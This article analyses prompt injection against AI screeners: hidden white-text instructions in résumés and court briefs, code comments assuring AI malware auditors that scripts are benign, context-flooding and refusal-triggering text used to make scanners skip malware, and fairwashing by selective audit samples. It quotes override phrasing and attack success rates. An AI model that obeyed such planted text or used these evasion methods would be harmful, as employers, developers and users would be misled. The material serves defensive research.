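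Recruitment software can make it harder to notice that text was hidden. Indeed's researchers found hidden instructions in the summary and skills fields of résumés. Plain text fields don't preserve color, so a check for white text or other hidden formatting has to happen when the file arrives, before its text is put into those fields.

Roughly a year before the Connecticut decision, Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel warned, in a passage that Techdirt quotes, that text hidden in a brief could bias an AI tool's summary of it or affect a check on whether the filing follows the rules. The opposing lawyers would answer the visible brief, while the judge would rely on a summary partly shaped by text that neither the lawyers nor the judge had read.

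Some lawyers then ran their own tests. Techdirt reports that some models quickly noticed the hidden text and pointed it out, while others did not. Without figures for each model, the tests mainly show that lawyers cannot rely on a model to warn them.

Software can check for hidden text by turning each page into an image, reading the words in the image, and comparing them with the text layer. Words that appear only in the text layer deserve a closer look, but many will be innocent. Scanned documents often carry an invisible text layer so that people can search them, and image descriptions for blind readers are normally hidden too. The comparison would also miss an instruction in ordinary black type on page 40, where a busy reader might never see it.

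### Indeed's tests on résumés

*Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, a paper by Akdemir and Levy presented in September 2025, reproduces 13 snippets from real résumés. Most tell the AI to disregard its instructions and call the applicant an excellent candidate. All 13 were written in very small white type. One snippet appears twice, word for word, and Akdemir and Levy say that many of the phrases circulate online as ways to "game the system". They do not say how many résumés they searched, so the examples show that applicants do this but not how common it is.

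Their experiments used a task from Indeed's own work. A model reads a résumé and a list of the employer's criteria, then labels each criterion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 for how well the résumé supports it. The researchers took 50 pairs of jobs and applicants, with 485 criteria in total, and compared the labels before and after they planted an instruction three times under the heading "Evaluation Instructions". They wrote ten instructions with the help of Google's Gemini 2.5. Combining these with five OpenAI models, twelve ways of writing the prompt and two output formats gave 1,200 experiments.

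An attack counted as successful if the share of 0 labels fell by a statistically significant amount, so the success rates are shares of experiments, not of applicants who got through. The share of 0 labels would have had to fall from 34 percent to about 23 percent, assuming it started at the same level as in the larger dataset the pairs came from and the researchers corrected for all 1,200 comparisons. An instruction with a smaller effect would count as a failure, even if it moved some applicants up an employer's list.

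By this measure, attacks succeeded in 0.8 percent of experiments on o4-mini, the most advanced reasoning model in the study, and in 21 percent on the older o3-mini. Among models that do not reason before answering, the rate was 10 percent for GPT-4.1, but 52 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and 49 percent for GPT-4.1 nano, which are cheaper. An employer with thousands of applications has a financial reason to choose a cheaper model.

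### Which defences helped

Akdemir and Levy first tested putting the résumé with the developer's own instructions, in a user's message, and in a tool message, which normally carries data that a program has fetched. With no other defence, attacks succeeded in 50, 52 and 54 percent of experiments, so the résumé's position in the model's input made little difference on its own.

They then added labels and warnings. In half of the experiments, they also had the model state in its output whether the résumé contained an attempt to manipulate it. The table gives attack success rates when the résumé was in a tool message, each based on 50 experiments.

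| Defence | Labels only | Labels and a report of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 34% |
| Tags marking the résumé as untrusted | 48% | 30% |
| Tags, and a warning not to take instructions from tool messages | 40% | 24% |
| Tags, and a warning that also covers tagged text | 30% | 14% |
| Tags, and a statement that this candidate is trying to manipulate the evaluation | 22% | 12% |
| The same, with the statement directly before and after the résumé | 12% | 12% |

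Tags did little without an explanation of what they meant. Asking the model to report manipulation helped in most of these set-ups, perhaps because it made the model look for an attack, but it did not help when the résumé was among the developer's instructions. The best defence put the résumé in a user's message, with tags around it and the statement both before and after it. Only 2 of 50 attacks then succeeded, both against GPT-4.1 nano.

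That statement accuses every applicant of cheating. The researchers had meant it for résumés that an earlier check had flagged. They were surprised that using it on all résumés seemed to do no harm, except that o4-mini sometimes refused to answer. But they had not yet measured how the defences affect label quality. Each experiment compared résumés with and without the planted text under the same prompt, so if the accusation made a model harsher toward everyone, both sets of labels would drop and the comparison would not show it. An employer would need to check for this before using the defence on honest applicants.

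The wording of the attack mattered too. The most successful instruction claimed that the chief executive had already chosen the candidate and that the file had to make the hire look merit-based. It worked in 47 percent of experiments across all models and defences. A plain order to ignore all instructions and rate the candidate as exceptional, which is closest to what real applicants wrote, worked in 17 percent. Most appeals to pity did worse, although a story about a single parent of three worked in 31 percent. Akdemir and Levy also found that three copies of an instruction worked better than one. Real applicants who paste in a single stock phrase have therefore probably had less success than the overall figures suggest.

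Four of the five models resisted all ten instructions under their best defence, but an applicant who rewrote the instructions to get around that defence could succeed more often. The researchers did not test this, and Nasr and colleagues found that most published defences fail when attackers do it. The tests were also only in English, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

### Penalties in court and in hiring

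A court knows who filed a document, and the opposing party has a reason to examine it. The court can also punish an attempt that had no effect, as Spader did. Lawyers risk more than Elliott did, because they can lose the right to practise.

It is less clear how much penalties deter people. Techdirt called Elliott's sanction fairly generous, and he had kept hiding messages even with a hearing a few days away. Above the Law, a legal news site, notes that fake citations have become more common even as the sanctions for them have increased. The comparison is imperfect because many fake citations come from carelessness, while hiding white text in a motion is deliberate. People who act deliberately should respond more to penalties if they expect someone to look.

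Employers usually reject applicants without giving a reason, and a rejected applicant can send the same résumé to the next company. Someone who applies for 100 jobs loses little if 20 employers find the hidden text, as long as those employers would probably have rejected the application anyway. A strong candidate risks more. Withholding reasons does help employers in one way, because applicants cannot easily learn which wording works.

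Akdemir and Levy would rather make the instruction fail than punish the person who submitted it. The applicant may be desperate, or may have used a résumé-writing tool that added the text without permission. Unlike Elliott, who got a hearing, an applicant whose tool added the text will never learn the reason for a silent rejection and will keep sending the same file.

### The argument that it is fair play

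People who hide text in a résumé can argue that they never agreed to let a machine judge them. They have a point, because applicants often cannot find out whether software will screen them, and refusing may mean giving up the job. In court, Spader could appeal to the principle, binding on both sides, that anything said to influence a decision should be said openly. Employers that do not disclose their screening are not being open either.

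But the complaint is against the employer, while much of the harm falls on competitors, as it does in peer review. If ten people get interviews and a hidden line moves someone from fifteenth place to tenth, the person who was tenth loses the interview, and that person never agreed to the software either. The text in the real résumés also doesn't correct a machine's mistakes, because it is a request for a top rating whatever the résumé contains. Akdemir and Levy class that with falsified credentials. They work for a company that screens résumés, but their objection would be just as valid if a rival applicant made it.

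The argument is stronger when an applicant only asks for a fair evaluation. Akdemir and Levy see no problem with doing so in a visible note, which they compare to formatting a name so that it does not reveal the applicant's background. They object when applicants hide the note from human readers or try to impose their own preferences on the system. Spader similarly told Elliott that he could have addressed any AI in plain, visible words.

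A hidden request for a human to read the résumé falls somewhere in between. It makes no false claim, and a visible version might annoy the recruiter. But it would still move the applicant ahead of others who didn't think of it, without the employer knowing why. If the request is visible, the recruiter can decide whether to grant it and whether to do the same for everyone else.

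## Malicious code that tells an AI scanner it is safe

Cloudflare lets customers run small programs called Workers on its servers. Some customers use them for phishing pages or to relay other people's traffic, so automated auditors read the scripts and classify them as malicious or benign. In March 2026 the company's analysts noticed a surge in scripts that set up VPNs and proxies. One script contained thousands of lines repeating a notice to AI auditors, in several languages, that the code was legitimate. The notices were comments, which a computer skips when it runs a program, so they could only influence a person or AI reading the code. The owner presumably wanted the auditor to classify the script as benign so that the proxy would keep running.

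Unlike hidden lines in a résumé, comments in code have an honest use. Programmers routinely write them to explain their code, and an auditor may need them to understand it. A scanner therefore has to decide how much to trust them.

### Cloudflare's experiment

Cloudflare first tested the tactic on snippets of about 2,000 tokens, in 2,700 calls to AI models. It seemed to backfire, because most of the cheaper models flagged more of the malicious code when it came with many safety claims. But a real auditor sees the whole script, so the researchers ran a larger test on 100 complete scripts that the company had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, including 52 for phishing and 35 for proxies. They made 23 versions of each script, with up to 1,000 safety notices in five languages, and gave them to three leading models and four cheaper ones.

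Cloudflare reports 18,400 calls in total. Reading every version once would take 16,100 calls with seven models and 18,400 with eight. Cloudflare does not explain the difference.

One of the cheaper models flagged 90 percent of the scripts when they contained no notices, 67 percent when they contained 20 and 72 percent when they contained 1,000. Four of the other six flagged more scripts with 20 notices than with none, one flagged the same number and one flagged fewer.

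Cloudflare considers the notices' share of the file more important. The average detection rate was 67.3 percent without notices, 53.3 percent when they made up less than 1 percent of the file, and about 99 percent when they made up more than half. The company concludes that a few notices in a lot of code can influence a model without causing it to treat the file as suspicious, but its figures by file size suggest a simpler explanation.

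| File size | Scripts | Detected with no notices | With 1 notice | With 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Across all 100 scripts, these rates average about 67 percent with no notices, 65 percent with one and 67 percent with 20. The notices made very little difference overall. The 33 largest files accounted for about four-fifths of the misses.

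Twenty notices can exceed 1 percent of a small file but not of a very large one. The group in which notices make up less than 1 percent of each file therefore probably contains more than its share of large files, which the models usually missed anyway. Without notices, the models caught 17.6 percent of files over 3 MB and about 91 percent of the rest. If half the verdicts in that group were on files over 3 MB, the average detection rate would be about 54 percent even if the notices had no effect. File size also complicates the 99 percent figure, because notices can fill half of a file only if the file is fairly small. Cloudflare does not give the mix of file sizes in each group, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

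The experiment also included no harmless scripts, so it did not measure the false alarm rate. This matters most for the model that started at 90 percent, which had the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can process at once), at 376 KB. Even if it caught all 67 of the smaller scripts, it must also have flagged about 23 of the 33 largest, although it could read at most about an eighth of each. The malicious code may have been in the part it read, or the model may flag almost anything.

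Other limitations make the results hard to check or generalise. Cloudflare does not name the models. It inserted the notices automatically, which may make them cruder than a real attacker's. It also had to shorten 47 of the 100 files to fit the models' limits. All the scripts came from its own platform, and its blocking rules had already caught them, so the sample leaves out any abuse those rules miss.

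### When false claims persuade a scanner

A model can obey a false notice as an instruction or accept it as evidence about the code. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested these two effects separately on compiled malware. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly classified 35 malicious Windows programs before the researchers altered them. Adding direct instructions to the files changed none of the verdicts, but adding a coherent false account of the program's purpose changed 30 of them to benign. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were harder to fool, though they often rated the malware as less severe or became less confident.

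Studies disagree about how well such stories work in source code comments. They mostly test whether a model can find a security flaw, which is a slightly different task from recognising malware. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) gave eight models 100 flawed programs, with and without comments claiming, for example, that a security team had already approved the code. Detection rates changed by −4 to +5 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. Thornton did not revise the comments after seeing how the models responded.

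Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in a different paper also called *ALIBI*, compared a fixed comment with an adaptive attacker. The fixed comment made four detectors change between 2.6 and 17.3 percent of their correct verdicts. The adaptive attacker, an AI model, read each detector's explanation and rewrote its comments to counter it. The attacker succeeded for more than 90 percent of the flaws on every detector.

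An attack counted as successful if any of up to 60 comments worked, so luck may have contributed. But the most persuasive type of comment worked about 37 percent of the time on the first try, well above the rate for the fixed comment. Wu and Nita-Rotaru also tested detectors that ran on small or fairly old models, of which GPT-4o was the largest, while Thornton included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither shows how well the newest models would resist an attacker who keeps revising the comments.

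There is some evidence that persistent attackers can get past review systems in real use. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes a study by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which misleading descriptions of code changes, refined over repeated attempts, hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from production review systems. Publicly visible review settings make this kind of refinement easier, according to *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026).

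*Trusting the Tool* also cites Shahriar and colleagues, who found that misleading context mainly changes how readily a model flags code, and has less effect on how well it distinguishes safe code from unsafe code. If an operator compensated by making the scanner quicker to flag all code, honest programmers would get more false alarms, while attackers' code would only return to the old level of scrutiny, because only attackers add the misleading context.

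### Why too many reassurances can backfire

Honest programmers have little reason to fill a script with notices telling an AI auditor that the code is harmless. When scripts contained 1,000 such notices, one of Cloudflare's cheaper models flagged 91 percent of them, up from 65 percent, and the average across the seven models rose from 68 to 75 percent. File size cannot explain this rise, because each model read versions of the same 100 scripts.

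Alexopoulos and colleagues similarly found that blunt attempts could make a reviewer suspicious. Thornton did not find this effect after accounting for the difficulty of the programs. Detection was 2 to 11 points higher with the more elaborate false comments, but those comments appeared only in the first 30 programs, which were easier than the rest. The models did about equally well on the same 30 programs without comments.

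A model can also flag code for poor reasons. One of Cloudflare's models flagged 68 percent of scripts with 1,000 English notices and 82 percent with 1,000 Russian ones, and described the Russian comments as signs of social engineering. Such a model might raise more false alarms for honest developers who write comments in Russian, but the experiment didn't test this because it included no harmless scripts.

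### Burying the code that matters

Programmers often combine their own code with other people's libraries in a single file, called a bundle. A bundle may contain a few malicious lines among megabytes of ordinary code. If the file exceeds the model's context window, the scanner has to split it, cut it short or skip it, and the model may never receive the malicious lines. Even if the whole file fits, the model has to find those lines among all the harmless ones.

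Cloudflare's low detection rate for files over 3 MB probably reflects both problems. The largest context window was 2.8 MB, so no model could read those files in full. The company reports that models also missed malicious code in files that did fit, but gives no separate figure.

Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026) confirm in *CASHEWS* that scanners miss more malicious code in large files. They studied packages on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code, and tested two kinds of scanner with three models each. The scanners could not process 14 to 31 percent of the 512 files longer than 25,000 tokens, and the researchers counted each of these failures as a benign verdict. The miss rate was 28 to 40 percent on these large files, compared with 7 to 12 percent on the full set of 4,884. Several of the researchers work for Socket, which sells such a scanner, but here they were documenting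 its weaknesses.

Attackers already exploit limits on how much text a model can process at once. In June 2026, attackers compromised an npm package with more than 100,000 weekly downloads and hid their code in a 4.5 MB file, too large for many models to process. The security company ESET mentions another npm package that repeated one stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the model's context window before it reached the malicious script.

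The evidence for dilution is weaker for files that fit in the model's window. *MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 on malicious JavaScript projects, either whole or reduced to the relevant lines. The model missed 16.3 percent of the whole projects that fitted in its window and 2.0 percent of the reduced versions. But in four other programming languages, it missed only between 0 and 3.7 percent of the whole projects. The relevant lines were also chosen by people who already knew where the malicious code was, information that no scanner has in practice.

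*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) isolates the effect better, though it uses ordinary prose instead of code. The researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added more and more harmless ones. The models became worse at finding the harmful sentences.

### When the scanner returns no verdict

A scanner can also fail by not returning a usable verdict. When a script contained 1,000 or more notices, two of Cloudflare's leading models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict in the required format. If the software blocks a script only when it receives the word "malicious", a script that triggers one of these responses gets through even though the model never classified it as safe.

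Missing answers can also make a detection rate look better than it is. Suppose a model flags 67 of 100 malicious scripts. After someone adds notices, it flags the same 67 but gives no usable answer on 12 that it used to miss. Leaving out those 12 raises the detection rate to 67 out of 88, or 76 percent. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers from its figures on the notices' share of the file, but does not say whether it also excluded them from its results for each model. In those results, detection rates for the two models that sometimes failed to give usable answers rose from 67 to 76 percent and from 62 to 75 percent.

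Some attackers now try to cause this failure on purpose. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages, with added text on a subject that AI models are trained to refuse. Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave the file to several models. Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis however Cohen submitted the file, and Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the file and identified the malware. The blocked models had often begun to describe the malicious code before the separate filter cut them off.

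ESET found the same trick in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. Neither case shows that the text got the malware past a working defence. The effect of such text depends on the model and its settings. In small tests on Claude Opus 4.6, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that the model dismissed provocative text as irrelevant or as a prompt injection. But in all three attempts, the model refused to analyse readable code with working malware-like functions. A scanner built on such a model could fail on real malware even if the attacker added no text aimed at the scanner.

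Cohen and ESET both recommend further checks whenever a model gives no answer. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues counted unread files as benign because, at the scale of npm, there are too many to check by hand. But the second check can be automatic. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) notes that ordinary pattern-matching rules and behavioural detection still work against this trick. Cohen's sample ran code at installation although the package was supposed to contain only type definitions, and a simple rule can catch that. An operator can also hold back a file until some check succeeds, but this delays honest developers with large bundles.

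### Five recommended defences

Cloudflare recommends that scanners remove comments, choose which code to show the model, replace variable names with neutral ones, ask narrower questions, and check claims against what the program does. It did not report testing any of these changes, but other researchers have tested some of them, or similar ones.

Removing comments is the simplest defense. Cloudflare's results give a rough idea of its effect, because a script without the planted notices is the original script. The model that fell from 90 to 67 percent would return to 90. But the model that rose from 65 to 91 percent would drop back to 65, because the notices are themselves a reason for suspicion. Software could avoid this loss by recording that a file contains messages to AI auditors before deleting them. Very large files would remain a problem either way.

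Deleting honest explanations can also hurt detection. When Thornton removed all comments, the detection rate fell from 93 to 89 percent for DeepSeek's model but rose from 94 to 97 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Wu and Nita-Rotaru instead had a second model delete only the comments that nobody could verify from the code. On each of the four detectors, fewer than 3 percent of the attacker's comments got past this filter. However, the attacker had written those comments to fool an unprotected detector and had no chance to revise them to get past the filter.

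Wu and Nita-Rotaru also tried telling the detectors not to trust comments. That cut the attacker's success rate from 96 to 42 percent on one detector but barely affected the other three. They also tried having the detector first analyse the code without comments, in a separate call. This stopped every attack on one detector, but 96 percent of attacks still succeeded on another because later stages could overrule the first analysis.

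For large files, the best-supported approach is to choose which code to show the model. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues built software that removes comments, decodes disguised code and splits bundles into their parts. It then looks for sensitive operations, such as sending data over the network, and keeps the code that leads to them. Finally, it shortens very long names and blocks of data. If the result is still too large, the scanner reads only the three most suspicious parts.

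With this software, the scanners could process at least 98.8 percent of the large files, and their miss rates fell by 8 to 19 percentage points. In the set-up with the biggest improvement, the miss rate fell from 34.3 to 15.7 percent, while the false alarm rate rose from 0 to 0.9 percent. Processing a large file took a median of 30 seconds. On the full set, which is mostly smaller files, one of the two scanners had a miss rate about 3.6 percentage points higher with two of its three models, so an operator would do better to use the software only on large files.

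Some malicious code was in the fourth most suspicious part, so the scanner never examined it. An attacker who knows how the software ranks the parts could try to get malicious code skipped this way. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues discuss such attacks but did not test them.

Replacing variable names with neutral ones would stop an attacker from using names that make harmful code look safe. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, misleading names persisted when Claude rewrote disguised code to make it readable. This gives some reason for concern, but it does not show that such names change a verdict on whether code is malicious. Honest names also help a reader understand a program, so replacing them could have the same drawback as deleting honest comments. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues replaced only very long names and did not separately measure how doing so affected verdicts.

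A narrower question, such as whether a script is a phishing page, gives the model something definite to look for. Thornton similarly ran ordinary code-checking tools first, then asked the models to verify the tools' findings. This had the highest detection rate of the study's four defences, 96.9 percent, and caught 27 of 57 flaws that the models had missed. However, Thornton had chosen only flaws that such tools can find, so the question often pointed to the answer. Real malware may not fit any question on a list. Asking several questions can also produce more false alarms than asking one. If each of four questions wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless scripts, together they could flag nearly 4 percent.

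The last defence is to compare what a file claims with what the program does. Choi, Jung and colleagues told the model to verify claims before believing them, which cut the number of malicious files it called benign from 30 to 15 out of 35. The model could only reason about information extracted from the file, much of which the attacker controlled. A check outside the file, such as whether the company named in the file signed it, would be harder to fake.

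Running the program gives evidence that does not depend on its author's description. *CyberDual* (2026) tested AI reviewers that could explore a project and run its code, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6-Sol. The reviewers still missed attacks when they did not read the planted lines or did not run the changed code. Running the project's own tests did not help, so a reviewer has to run the changed code itself.

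## Fairness audits on data chosen by the audited company

A company that picks which of its past decisions an auditor sees can pass a fairness audit with nothing but genuine records.

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, by Lafargue and colleagues, measures how far a company can manipulate the sample it discloses before someone with all the data would notice. The company's model makes yes-or-no decisions, and the auditor sees only the disclosed sample. The study adds a supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator or a court-appointed expert, which can obtain the full dataset and check whether the sample was representative. The company is liable if its model is unfair, and also if the auditor could not have discovered this from the sample.

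### The ratio and the 0.8 threshold

The score is the disparate impact ratio:

DI = min(p₀, p₁) / max(p₀, p₁)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the two groups that receive a favourable decision. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and many rules and norms set the minimum at 0.8. This threshold, known as the four-fifths rule, goes back to 1978 US guidelines on employee selection. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) restated it as a property of a dataset, which made it easy for software to check.

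Sources disagree about how much legal weight the number has. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls the four-fifths rule the dominant US test for adverse impact. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues that a legal case starts with a suitable statistical comparison against the relevant population, for which the rule is a poor statistic, and then turns to mitigation and defences. Unlike a significance test, a fixed threshold ignores sample size, so it treats 0.8 from 100 records the same as 0.8 from 100,000.

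Suppose a lender has 10,000 past applicants, half of them men and half women, and sends the auditor 1,000 records.

| | Full data | Submitted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 2,500 of 5,000 (50%) | 225 of 500 (45%) |
| Women approved | 1,500 of 5,000 (30%) | 180 of 500 (36%) |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.60 | 0.80 |

A proportional sample would have contained 250 approved men and 150 approved women. The lender has replaced 25 approved men with refused men, and 30 refused women with approved women. Only 55 of the 1,000 records differ, all of them belong to real applicants, and the overall approval rate has risen only from 40 to 40.5 percent.

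### From fair explanations to fair samples

Researchers call this kind of deception fairwashing. The term first applied to explanations of models. *Fairwashing* (2019) showed that a company can produce simple explanations of an unfair model that make it look fairer than it is. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such an explanation can also justify later decisions it was not built to cover, and can carry over to other models.

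*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) describes how a company could make a sample chosen to look fair harder to detect. A company can sort its records into four piles by group and decision, then draw however many it wants from each, as the lender did. But approved applicants tend to have higher incomes, so a sample with extra approved women makes women look richer than they are, and someone who knows the real income distribution may notice. Stealthily biased sampling draws the same number of records from each pile, but selects them so that incomes and other features stay as close as possible to those in the original data.

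In a simulated loan business, the method cut the demographic parity gap from 0.2 to below 0.1. With a suitably chosen approval rate, statistical tests on income rejected the sample about 5 percent of the time, as often as they would reject an honest one. However, the tests compared only 200 disclosed records with 200 reference records, and the tester knew who had applied but not who had received a loan.

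Fukuchi and colleagues also used records from COMPAS, a US tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Florida's open-records laws had made the whole dataset public, which allowed ProPublica journalists to show racial bias in the scores. The researchers imagined that the company had instead chosen 2,000 of 4,000 records to release. The racial gap in the released records was much smaller, and by their measure the release was as close to independent reference data as a random selection would have been.

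The original method is slow on large datasets. Yamamoto and Hara (2025) set out to solve this problem in *Fast Stealthily Biased Sampling Using Sliced Wasserstein Distance*.

### Two ways to stay close to the real data

Lafargue and colleagues give the inspector much more information, because their supervisory authority sees every record along with the decision. Their auditee therefore has to solve a harder problem:

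minimise d(P, Q), subject to DI(P) ≥ 0.8

Q is the distribution of the full data, P is the distribution from which the audited company draws its sample, and d measures how far apart they are. The company's best way to cheat depends on which d the authority uses.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum, over all possible records z, of P(z) × log(P(z)/Q(z)). An auditee that wants to keep it small leaves every record unchanged and alters only each record's chance of entering the sample. Because the ratio depends only on group and decision, people in the same group who received the same decision get the same weight. To produce the lender's sample, approved women would be 1.2 times as likely to appear as in an honest draw, refused women 0.91 times, approved men 0.9 times and refused men 1.1 times.

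The Wasserstein distance measures how far records would have to move to turn one dataset into the other. The audited company moves a few records just far enough to change the audit's result. It can alter an applicant's features until the model changes its decision, although this sometimes creates impossible records, such as an age of −1. One variant avoids that by moving each feature to the nearest value found in the data. A simpler method changes only the recorded group or decision, which would fail if the auditor could run the model on the same record. A matching method replaces a record with a similar real one that helps the company's result, in effect counting some people twice and leaving others out.

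The figures below show how much each method had to change Adult, a standard dataset of census records, to raise its ratio from 0.30 to 0.8.

| Method | Wasserstein distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting real records | 0.28–0.35 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Altering features | 0.08–0.13 | Infinite |
| Altering group or decision | 0.05 | Infinite |
| Matching with similar real records | 0.06 | 0.03 |

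Reweighting uses only real applicants, but approved and refused applicants differ in many ways, so changing the mix also shifts the distributions of all their other features. Altered records stay close to the originals, but many match nobody in the full data. Q gives such a record a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. An authority could also detect these records by looking up each one submitted. Matching scores well on both measures because it moves records only a short distance, to the records of real people.

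### Setting the threshold for suspicion

Even an honest sample differs from the full data by chance, so the authority first estimates how much difference is normal. It draws many random samples of the same size as the auditee's, measures how far each one is from the full data, and finds the distance that 95 percent of them fall within. The auditee's sample fails the test if it is further from the full data than that.

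Lafargue and colleagues use seven tests, and a sample escapes detection only if it passes all of them. Three distance measures (KL, Wasserstein and maximum mean discrepancy) each provide two tests, one on complete records and one on group and decision alone. The seventh applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two distributions, to the decisions within each group.

This strictness can harm honest companies. Each test has a false alarm rate of 5 percent, and if the seven were independent, about 30 percent of honest samples would fail at least one. The tests overlap a good deal, so the real figure should be lower, but an authority that treated any single failure as fraud would still accuse some companies falsely. It could require stronger evidence before a sample fails each test, but it would then miss more manipulation.

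The study assumes that the auditee is an adaptive attacker that knows which tests the authority will run. Since the auditee also has the full data, it can run the tests itself before it submits anything. The researchers drew 100 samples from each manipulated distribution and kept the fairest one that passed. If none passed, they lowered the target ratio by 0.05 and tried again. Their results are therefore the best of many attempts, which is reasonable because a company could easily make those attempts in private. In the successful cases, the median number of draws needed was only four.

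### The highest ratios that escaped

The researchers trained a neural network on each of seven public datasets, and each network served as the system under audit. The full data had 5,000 records for Adult and 20,000 for each of the others. The table gives the highest ratio any method achieved without failing a test.

| Dataset | True ratio | 10% sample | 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
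| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The auditee reached the 0.8 threshold with both sample sizes on three of the seven datasets, and never came near it on the other four. The income and travel time data started fairly close to the threshold, so they needed only a modest change. The fraud data started at 0.35 and is a special case because very few of its outcomes are positive.

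Combining different tests helped. The methods that alter records made no progress on the employment, public coverage and fraud data, mainly because the KL tests rejected every sample. The two tests based on maximum mean discrepancy added little. Removing them changed most ceilings by at most a few hundredths, and the largest change was from 0.80 to 0.85, on the fraud data with the 20 percent sample.

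Giving the authority the decisions also helped. When Lafargue and colleagues tried stealthily biased sampling on the Adult dataset, only 5 of 10,000 samples passed all seven tests. The best of those reached 0.47, with a 10 percent sample. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this older method because it always targets equal rates, even when a smaller improvement would be easier to hide.

The problem also occurs with images. In an experiment on photographs of celebrities, three image classifiers had true ratios of about 0.35. With 10 percent samples, manipulated selections usually reached ratios of 0.95 or more without being detected, even when the tests compared what the images showed instead of raw pixels. With 20 percent samples, the highest undetected ratios were between 0.4 and 0.7.

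These results all come from simulations. The researchers built the networks for the study without trying to make them fair, and they note that retraining can shift a model's ratio by more than 0.1. The results show what a competent cheat could do with these datasets, but they don't measure how many companies try.

### Why small samples and rare outcomes favour the auditee

The lender's sample of 1,000 would probably fail a check against the full data, because only about one honestly drawn sample in a thousand would differ that much from the expected numbers of approved men and women. If the auditor had asked for 200 records instead, the lender could have sent records for 100 men, 45 of them approved, and 100 women, 36 of them approved. The ratio would still be 0.80, but about a quarter of honestly drawn samples would differ as much from the expected numbers.

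The lender has to shift the percentages by the same amount whatever the sample size, but the chance variation that hides the shift shrinks as the sample grows. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) shows that the margin of error for the ratio itself falls with the square root of the number of records, so four times as many records halve it.

With 200 records, the lender hardly needs an algorithm to find a sample that passes. Roughly 5 percent of random samples that size would show a ratio of 0.8 or more by chance, so a lender that privately drew a dozen samples and submitted the best one would have nearly an even chance of passing.

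The number of records a company submits probably matters more than the percentage of its data they represent. Adult and the employment data both have a true ratio of 0.30. On Adult, the highest ratio that went undetected was 0.54 with 500 records and 0.42 with 1,000. On the employment data, it was 0.37 with 2,000 records and 0.36 with 4,000. The two datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a rule that asks every company for 10 percent of its data would be weakest for companies with little data.

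When positive cases are rare, a large sample can be as unreliable as a small one. About 1 percent of cases in the bank fraud data are positive, so a sample of 2,000 contains about 20. If the two groups were equal in size, a true ratio of 0.35 would mean about 15 positives in one and 5 in the other. Swapping five records in each group would make it 10 and 10, a perfect score, and changing ten records out of 2,000 would barely affect a test that compares whole datasets. Even an honest sample with so few positives could easily show a ratio anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.95. When outcomes are this rare, an auditor should set a minimum number of positive cases in each group as well as a minimum number of records.

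In the fraud data, the audit result also depends heavily on which outcome the ratio counts. A positive case is a suspected fraud, which is bad for the customer. If the auditor instead counted customers whom the model did not flag, the rates would be about 98.5 and 99.5 percent, for a ratio of 0.99, and the company would pass without cheating.

### Why test the sample if the authority has everything?

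An authority that can run the seven tests already has the group and decision for every record, so it can calculate the true ratio directly, as Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge. For the income data it would get 0.67, whatever sample the company had sent. The authority therefore doesn't need to test the sample to find out whether the system is unfair.

The tests do help show whether the company deceived the auditor, which is a separate ground for liability. A company whose sample passes all seven can say that it was lucky, so the ceilings in the results table measure how far a company can exaggerate and still have a plausible excuse. They do not show that an authority with the full data would be fooled about the system.

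The authority may step in only during a regulatory review or a lawsuit, and the auditor's verdict stands until then. The auditor has no full dataset to compare with, so a company that expects no review does not have to stop at 0.54 or 0.95 and could send a sample with a ratio of 1 for any of the seven datasets. The study assumes that the auditor is honest, whereas *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers one who colludes with the audited platform.

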